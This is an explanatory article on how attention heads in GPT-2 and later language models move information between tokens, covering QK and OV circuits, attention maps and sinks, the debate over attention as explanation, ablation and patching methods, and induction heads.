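# Attention heads that link distant context in GPT-2 and later dialogue models

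## How an attention head carries information from one word to a later one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind GPT-2, Claude and nearly every other current language model. A transformer handles text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word. Most of its parts work on one position at a time, and only attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Without them, a transformer could do little better than guess each next word from the one before it. For example, attention heads carry a name forward from the first line of a story when the model uses it again a page later.

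Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, have worked out in detail what some attention heads do. Many of their best-known examples come from one small, fairly old model.

### GPT-2 and its tokens

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues text, in February 2019. OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), and did not build it for conversation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on the model, considers dialogue as a source of training but calls it "overly restrictive", since the web already holds a vast amount of text that can be collected without interaction. OpenAI's announcement mentions dialogue agents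 only as a possible later use, though researchers soon trained dialogue models such as DialoGPT from GPT-2.

GPT-2 came in four sizes. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so L5H1 is the second head of the sixth layer. The model has a width of 768, meaning it keeps a vector of 768 numbers at every position, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers (768 divided by 12). Its context, the most text it can take in at once, is 1,024 tokens. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million parameters, but the usual figure today is 124 million.

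A token is the unit of text the model reads. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built by byte-pair encoding, a method that gives common strings their own token and splits rarer ones into pieces. A leading space is part of the token. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello world" begins with token number 15496, but with a space in front it begins with 18435. The model has to learn that these two tokens mean the same thing. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found heads in very small models that partly specialise in handling such differences. The name "Ralph" is one token, " Ralph", after a space, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. When such a head reaches a bare "R", it attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the odds that "alph" comes next.

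### The residual stream

The vector at each position starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it twice. First the 12 heads add their outputs, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that works on each position separately, adds its own. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At the end,

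$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m,$$

and the model multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Before each reading of the stream the model also rescales the vector (layer normalization), a step that explanations usually leave out of the formulas.

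Because a head's output is added to the residual stream, it stays there for every later layer to use unless a later component adds its negative. Each head writes in at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so many heads can share the stream without much interference.

### One head, step by step

At the current position $i$, a head compares the stream there with the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. GPT-2 never attends forwards. The head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn a stream vector into 64 numbers each:

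$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

The query $q_i$ describes what would count as a match for the current position, the key $k_j$ describes what position $j$ has to match against, and the value $v_j$ is the content on offer there. The head takes the dot product of query and key, divides it by the square root of the head size (here 8) to get a score $s_{ij}$, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

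$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Those weights are the attention pattern. The head then mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the mixture back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

Suppose a head gives three earlier tokens scores of 4, 1 and 0. (A real head would also score the current token, which this example omits for simplicity.) The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.95, 0.06), which is nearly a copy of the first token's value.

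The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A lead of 3 points makes one weight about 20 times another, whether the scores are 4 and 1 or 104 and 101. The weights also have to sum to one, so a head always reads from at least one token. If the first token's score fell from 4 to 0, the weights would become roughly 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the head would write a blend of information from all three tokens, whether or not it was relevant. Trained models often direct such surplus attention to the first token of the text, which then serves as an attention sink.

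### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these steps fall into two separable halves. The query and key matrices act only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and the value and output matrices only through theirs, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head in this compact form:

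$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and in what form it writes the copy. These two roles can be cleanly separated by running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns fixed. In an attention-only model, ignoring layer normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

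Because a head's QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that promotes correct phrases can also promote wrong ones, as Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. For example, a head may learn to promote "mind" when "keep" is followed later by "in", and "bay" when "keep" is followed later by "at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". But its OV circuit acts only on "keep", so it raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" in both places, and the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Much of what such heads do is simpler copying. In a one-layer model, a summary statistic computed from the OV circuits indicated that 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues treat the statistic as strong evidence, not proof.

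Heads in later layers can use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream, which is called composition. If an earlier head's output enters a later head's query or key, it changes where the later head attends. If it enters the value, it changes what information the later head carries, and the two heads act like a single head that can reach further back in the text.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

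Working out a head's function from its weights alone is rarely practical in a full-sized model, so researchers mostly run the model, record what the head does and interfere with the head.

The attention pattern is the easiest evidence to obtain, and it is a good source of hypotheses because it shows exactly where a head attended on a given text. It does not show how the head affected the prediction. The pattern comes from the QK circuit alone, while the effect also depends on the OV circuit and everything downstream. A weight of 0.94 on a position whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, so Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that also count the size of the vector each weight multiplies. By the middle layers, the residual stream at a position contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions as well as information about the word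 there, so a head that attends to a comma may be collecting information about the whole clause.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two groups of heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the same name in a sentence. The groups look alike on an attention map, but one raises the name's logit and the other lowers it. Cases like this contributed to a long dispute over whether attention explains a model's output at all. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace that dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

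A head's direct effect on the logits gets at what it writes. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and one can work out a single head's share by multiplying its output by the unembedding vector of a candidate token:

$$\text{direct effect on token } w = h \cdot W_U[w].$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually compare the logits of two candidate words, such as the right name and a wrong one. One run of the model is enough to calculate how much each head contributes to the difference.

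The figure covers only the direct path from the head to the output. Measuring an effect that passes through later layers requires intervening on the running model, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The figure leaves out the most for early heads because, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), later heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and an MLP can make it relevant to the answer only afterwards, which no linear measure will detect. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* that in Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model, the two components with the largest direct effect had a markedly lower total effect.

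Direct effects can also make a head seem to use context that it ignores. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 write the negative of L0H2's output and together erase about 90% of it. Most of the erasure stopped when the researchers removed L0H2's output from the values those heads read. They then gave the model the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which it completes with "bottom". L0H2's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top", but it stayed the same when they fed that head 300 unrelated texts instead, so this apparent contribution cannot have depended on the cupboard sentence. This is one head in one small model, and the other heads they checked on these prompts behaved as expected, but testing a head on unrelated text is easy and worth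 doing.

Ablation is a blunter method that removes a head's output and measures how much worse the model does. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant input. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This kept the information that the head was passing on a name but removed the information about which name.

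If performance drops sharply when a head is ablated, the model was relying on that head for the task, at least under the conditions of the test. A small drop is weaker evidence that the head was unimportant, because other heads can compensate for its loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5% because other heads compensated.

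A coding error can also make the procedure go wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output in GPT-2 small. $W_O$ has already mixed all 12 heads together by that point, so the code removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. Huang compared it with a correct version on a copying task, in which the model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

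Ablation did find heads that matter when it was done correctly. Huang picked the top five heads on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the model already got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and the right word can become less probable but remain the top answer. But it is doubtful that the five heads do anything specific to copying. The evidence that removing them affects copying more than arithmetic was weak in the main run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Four of the five are in the first two layers, and none is L5H5 or L6H9, two heads that Wang and colleagues found respond to repeated sequences in the same model. Much else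 in the model probably depends on those early heads, whatever the task.

Activation patching gives the most specific evidence of the four methods. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a character's name, then reruns the first prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the second. If the prediction shifts towards the answer that fits the second prompt, the head's output carried information that distinguishes the two. The choice of prompts determines what information the test can detect, so a carelessly chosen pair gives a vague result. A refinement called path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives from the head, which tests the link between those two components.

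The rest of the model runs normally during a patching test, so, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions, a change in the answer does not prove that the patched heads could produce that change alone. Patching and ablation can also give different results without either being wrong, because patching in a head's output may change the answer even if other components would preserve the answer when that head is removed.

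Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a head can pass several of these tests without having the role it seems to have. The study covers three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and its detailed example is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, L0H0, over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also read information about the task from the selected heads. These results would be consistent with a head that holds the instruction "add".

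Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Output from a prompt that also called for subtraction raised it even more, by 1.338, so the patch was moving general context about the prompt and not the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head's output carried the operation cleanly into a new prompt in any of them. A related method did recover reusable states of a different kind, so a simple fault in the procedure is less likely, but Quirke does not conclude that no component holds such an instruction.

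## Attention maps of GPT-2: how far back each head looks

An attention map is a picture of one head's attention pattern on one text. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports statistics from the maps of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov sampled 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of the model's training text, and used 10,000 of them for the statistics. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, so the study covers how far back a head attends within a sentence. Vig and Belinkov left dialogue and longer texts to later work.

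### Mean distance

For each head they calculated the average number of tokens its attention spans, counting each pair of tokens in proportion to the attention between them:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(t)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(t)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(t)$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in sentence $t$. A head that always attends to the previous token has a mean distance of 1. A head that splits its attention evenly between the previous token and the tenth one back has a mean distance of 5.5, although it never attends to anything five or six tokens away. Vig and Belinkov therefore also measured each head's entropy, which rises as attention spreads over more tokens.

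Mean attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers and shortest in layers 2 to 4. It was somewhat longer in layers 0 and 1 than in layers 2 to 4, perhaps because many heads there spread their attention thinly over all preceding tokens. Heads differed widely, even within one layer, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens across the model.

L5H1 had the longest mean attention distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, or about half an average sentence. Long-range heads tended to have diffuse attention (the correlation between distance and entropy was 0.61), but L5H1 had one of the lowest entropies in the model, 0.41. It concentrates on individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart.

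In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) averaged attention over all of GPT-2 small's heads, using texts of up to 512 tokens. Compared with a token 5 back, a token 10 back received about half as much attention and a token 50 back about a tenth as much. Beyond 50 tokens, the average hardly fell. Averaging over all heads would hide the pattern of an individual head like L5H1.

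### Grammar or position

Vig and Belinkov also asked whether heads follow grammar. They used a parser to mark dependency relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and calculated the share of each head's attention that connected related words. The share was highest in the middle layers, peaking in layers 2 to 4.

A head can score well on this measure without responding to grammar at all. To detect such cases, Vig and Belinkov measured how much a head's attention varies with the content of the text:

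$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|a_{ij}(t) - \bar{a}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(t)}$$

where $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the head's average weight between those two positions over all sentences. The result is 0 for a head whose pattern is the same whatever the words are, and it cannot exceed 1. L4H11 had the highest share of grammatical attention in the model, 42%, and the lowest variability, 0.004. It simply attends to the previous token, and in this corpus neighbouring tokens are grammatically related 42% of the time. At a distance of five tokens the figure is 7%, so short reach alone could account for part of the peak in layers 2 to 4.

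Other heads were clearly sensitive to content. L11H2 attended from a comma back to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", which would help the model predict the state or country that follows. These descriptions came from the sentences that produced each head's strongest attention, and most heads responded to more than one type of pattern.

### The attention sink

On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads the figure was over 97%. Vig and Belinkov excluded this attention from all the statistics above, which it would have badly distorted. A head that put all its attention on the first token of a 28-token sentence would have a mean distance of 13.5 tokens, nearly as long as L5H1's, without picking out anything in the sentence. They proposed that heads attend to the first token by default when nothing relevant appears elsewhere.

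Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the model produces this default. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to each head's query, a detail that simplified formulas leave out. The score between two positions (before the division by 8, and without a similar bias on the key) is then

$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K) = x_i W_Q \cdot x_j W_K + b_Q \cdot x_j W_K .$$

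The last term does not depend on $i$. It is a bonus that position $j$ receives from every later token, whatever that token is.

The bonus is very large for the first position. The first layer's MLP turns the learned vector for position 1 into a signal with extreme values in three of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. In most later heads, the key matrix and query bias give those three dimensions unusual weight. These heads therefore attend mainly to the first token unless another token matches the query well enough to outweigh the bonus.

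Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, a mix of ordinary language, maths problems and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, excluding the first three layers and the last layer, where sinks are weaker.

| Change to the model | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Zero the first word's embedding | 56.1% |
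| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of places 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 55.7% |
| Zero the query bias in every layer | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme dimensions | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 56.3% |

Erasing the word made almost no difference to the sink, but changing its position signal almost eliminated it. High attention to the first token is therefore not evidence that a head is using the word itself. This account is incomplete, since much of the sink remains without the query bias, and it explains how GPT-2 produces a sink but not why training favours one. It also does not directly apply to other models. Sinks appear in later models such as Mistral-7B, and in designs that have no query bias, no MLPs or no position vectors,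 so other networks must produce them differently.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Sinks are easy to filter out once one knows about them. It is harder to tell whether attention to any other word means that the word influenced the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention usually does not explain a model's predictions. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. A single attention layer then weighted the words, and a classifier used the weighted mixture for tasks such as judging a film review or finding a diagnosis in hospital notes.

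If attention explains a prediction, it should at least agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's input. On film reviews the rank correlation was only about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.67 in a simpler model that processes each word separately, which suggests that the two measures disagree partly because the first model's vectors already contain information about neighbouring words.

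They then held the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the predicted score was the same. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception. Moving the attention did change those predictions, probably because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of the disease.

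Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no model had produced these substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

Some of the tasks were poor tests because the models barely needed attention for them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

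Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence came from reusing attention weights. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation and tested it with different sets of weights. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the trained recurrent model, which evidently contained information about which words matter. They also managed to train complete models that made the same predictions with different attention. The resulting weights mostly worked poorly in the simple network, which scored 0.503 with them on diabetes, but they worked as well as the originals on a second medical task, classifying anaemia.

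Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They accepted that the alternative weights should concern anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. This seems right. Their experiment shows that attention tends to pick out useful words across a dataset, but a person looking at one map usually wants to know whether a particular prediction depended on a particular word, and Jain and Wallace's doubts still apply to that question.

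### Mixed information in deep layers

Both sides used models with one layer of attention. GPT-2 has twelve, and after the first layer, heads attend to positions that already combine information from several words.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how information from different words mixes in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads text in both directions. They used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. A word's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The word was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a simple linear map could identify it from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. But a later head can respond to information that came from elsewhere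 in the text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends to the word "a" because an earlier head had written a Zambia-related feature there.

Attention maps can be a poor guide to which words affect a model's prediction. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The model used GPT-2's type of block but allowed words to attend to later words. They measured how much each word mattered by blanking it out, then compared the results with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

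Abnar and Zuidema proposed a correction called attention rollout, which traces attention back to the original words by multiplying the weights through all the layers below. It accounts for the residual stream by assuming that half of each position's content stays where it was. Rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. On a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, with gradients as the measure of importance, neither raw attention nor the corrected versions got above 0.14. Rollout still uses only attention weights, so it doesn't account for what the OV circuits copy.

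Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not determine its attention weights when the text has many more tokens than the head's vectors have numbers. GPT-2's heads, like BERT's, combine value vectors of 64 numbers, so with several hundred tokens, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. The map accurately records the weights the model used, but some of the differences it shows may have had no effect on the head's output.

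### From maps to interventions

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) treats the dispute as still open and looks for ways to combine attention weights with other explanation methods. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which concerns predicting the laws that apply to a legal case, defends attention as a partial explanation. It tests this by deleting the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes, so even this defence relies on an intervention.

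Other recent results show that a model's behaviour can differ even when its attention is nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a model told not to use a certain word. The mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% of attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it avoided it, while "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so one or two heads could still have behaved differently.

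Dangal and Shakya added a constant to every head's scores for articles, prepositions and punctuation, which raised attention to those tokens by 16–24%. GPT-2's predictions did not improve significantly at any distance. They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive", but they confirmed the increase only for tokens five back, and they pushed all heads in the same direction at once, which is a weak test of what any particular head does. They also argue, less convincingly, that the fall-off in attention does not predict retrieval, because OPT-1.3B retrieved a name from 80 tokens back more often than LLaMA-3.2-1B (84% against 58.5%). But LLaMA's attention falls off faster, so we would expect it to do worse if the two were linked.

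Researchers now mostly use ablation and patching, rather than attention maps, to determine what a particular head does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls such causal tests the "gold standard" for locating the components behind a behaviour. These tests require far more computation than recording an attention pattern does.

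## Induction heads: repeating what followed a word earlier

L5H1, the head in GPT-2 small that attends furthest back, responds mainly when several words in a row match earlier text. It is an induction head, a type of head that makes the model more likely to follow a repeated word with whatever followed it earlier. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, and other researchers have since found them in models of many sizes.

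### One repeated name

Suppose a story mentions Nora Finch, and the word "Nora" appears again after a page about other people. If each name is a single token, GPT-2 small can predict "Finch" in two steps.

In the first step, L4H11, a previous-token head, attends from the original "Finch" to the token before it, "Nora", and copies information about that token into the residual stream at "Finch". The stream there now holds information about both words.

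In the second step, an induction head such as L5H5 or L6H9 produces a query at the later "Nora" that matches any position marked with "Nora" as its preceding word. "Finch" has that mark, so the head attends to it. The head's OV circuit then copies "Finch", which raises its logit as the next token.

In symbols, leaving out layer normalization and all other components, the stream at position $j$ becomes $x_j + x_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ once the previous-token head has written to it. The induction head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ therefore contains the term

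$$\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \left(x_{j-1} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}},$$

which is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. The token at $j$ does not appear in it. That token has little influence on where the head attends, but it determines what the head copies.

A one-layer model cannot do this. The score between two positions depends only on the stream at those two positions, and in the first layer the stream at "Finch" contains nothing about the word before it. One-layer models copy more crudely. A head might raise the logit of "Finch" after any word that "Finch" could plausibly follow, whether or not the story has used the two together. An induction head uses what followed the word earlier in the text, so it also works for pairs of words that never occurred together in training. If the current word is new to the text, the head attends to the first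 token and adds almost nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account by giving a two-layer model the same string of random tokens three times in a row. The model could not rely on which words usually go together, but its induction heads still attended to the token after each earlier copy of the current token. The weights also fit the account. For each induction head, they multiplied together the matrices that match one token with another and, separately, those that copy a token to the output. Both products had mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that they turn a vector into one pointing in a similar direction, as matching a token with itself or copying it requires.

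### How L4H11 finds the previous position

GPT-2's position vectors lie along a helix, as *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes. The head L4H11 does not depend on matching each position's vector with the one before, though a head could in principle find the previous token this way. L4H11's attention pattern hardly changes when the positions within each group of ten neighbours share one vector.

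Much of GPT-2's information about position comes from the rule that a token never attends to later tokens. Some heads in the earliest layers spread their attention roughly evenly over every token up to the current one. Each position has one more token to attend to than the position before it, so the output of these heads varies, and later heads can use it as a signal of position.

Several heads in layers 1 to 3, including L2H2 and L3H3, use that signal to attend to the previous token. Near the current position, their scores rise from one token to the next, which alone would favour the current token. But these heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. The method is rough, and on average L2H2 and L3H3 give the previous position only about three times as much attention as the next most favoured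 distance. They also have trouble when a word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then gets a low score too.

L4H11 combines the output of these earlier heads and attends to the previous token about 100 times as strongly as to tokens at any other distance. Blurring the position signal across groups of ten tokens just before L2H2 badly disrupts that head's attention pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 has very little effect. L4H11's pattern does break down when every fifth token in layers 0 to 3 can't attend to the token before it, even if the original position vectors are intact.

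An intervention also connects L4H11 to copying. When GPT-2 small repeats the string "ninja turtle pirate", it gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". Redirecting L4H11 so that it marks "pirate" as the word after "ninja", and doubling the head's output, changes the prediction to 65% "pirate" and 26% "turtle". Without the doubling, the prediction changes little, probably because later heads also use the marks left by the less precise previous-token heads. L4H11's mark can therefore redirect the copying, but the test does not show that the model normally depends on this one head.

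Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found signs of the same link in the weights alone. They measured how far the 64 dimensions that one head writes to overlap with the 64 that a later head's key matrix reads from:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_m,$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the angles between the best-aligned directions in the two sets. The result is 64 if the two coincide, and about 5.3 on average for random ones. L4H11 and another previous-token head, L5H6, had some of the highest overlaps with the keys of induction heads. L5H6 cannot be helping L5H5, which is in the same layer, so it can only feed induction heads from layer 6 onwards. A high overlap is weak evidence by itself, however. L4H7, which mostly attends to its own position, also overlapped strongly with many later heads.

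GPT-2 may have a second way to do induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a route that works through the query. An earlier head attends from the second "Nora" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This route also needs two layers, but it doesn't need a previous-token head. It is available to GPT-2 because the model adds position vectors to the residual stream, as many later models do not.

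The standard account can leave out a lot, even in a small model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests it by replacing activations with ones from other texts wherever the account implies the swap should not matter. The account explained 35% of the loss. A somewhat more general version explained 89%, because the induction heads also used information that reached them by paths other than the previous-token heads and the original word vectors.

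### Scoring heads on random tokens

Researchers identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour, because finding them by reading the weights is impractical. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

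The usual induction score covers only the first property. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, generate 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, and repeat them as $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. They then add up the attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token after its match in the first:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}.$$

They average this over 1,000 sequences and rescale it to between 0 and 1. A head that only did induction would score close to 1, and one that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would score about 0.01. The score takes little compute, and *Induction Mosaic* maps a similar one for every head in about 40 open models.

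The prefix-matching score depends only on attention, so a head can score high without copying much directly. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. It seemed to help with translation, and they suspected that later layers had to process its output further.

### The jump during training

Olsson and colleagues made a much larger claim than that some heads repeat phrases. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to make better predictions as it gets more text to work from. They measured it as

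$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_{n}$ is the average loss at the $n$th token of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it falls as predictions improve. A gap of 0.4 between the two positions means that the right token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

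They followed 34 models, from 1 to 40 layers, through training. In every model with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change produced a visible bump in the overall training loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

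Changes in how well the models predicted particular words also fitted the explanation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", as expected if an induction head were repeating "Dursley" from the two earlier cases of "Mrs Dursley".

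None of this rules out some other change at the same point in training. The jump did not coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared in small models trained on different texts. But models trained on the same texts were all given the texts in the same order. The researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, spaced further and further apart, so the shape of the curve is less certain for those models.

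To test the connection more directly, they changed the architecture so that a head could do induction without help from an earlier layer. Each head got a trainable number $\alpha$ that let it mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. The key at "Finch" could then contain information about "Nora" from the start. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is better evidence than the timing alone. It still doesn't show that large models, which have room for many other mechanisms, use induction for most of their in-context learning.

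The most direct evidence came from ablating heads in small attention-only models, where induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the measured in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Those heads helped with ordinary prediction, so removing them left more tokens for which earlier text could make a difference. A drawback of defining in-context learning as a difference between two losses is that a model can score higher by predicting worse.

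Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models because of the cost. Instead, they looked for induction heads in those models that did more than literal copying. They gave one head lines of text that followed four templates, each labelled with a number. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. The same head also copied random sequences, so it met the literal definition too. A few chosen heads show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* attributes copying by meaning to separate "concept-level" heads.

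Their own grading of the evidence reflects these gaps:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
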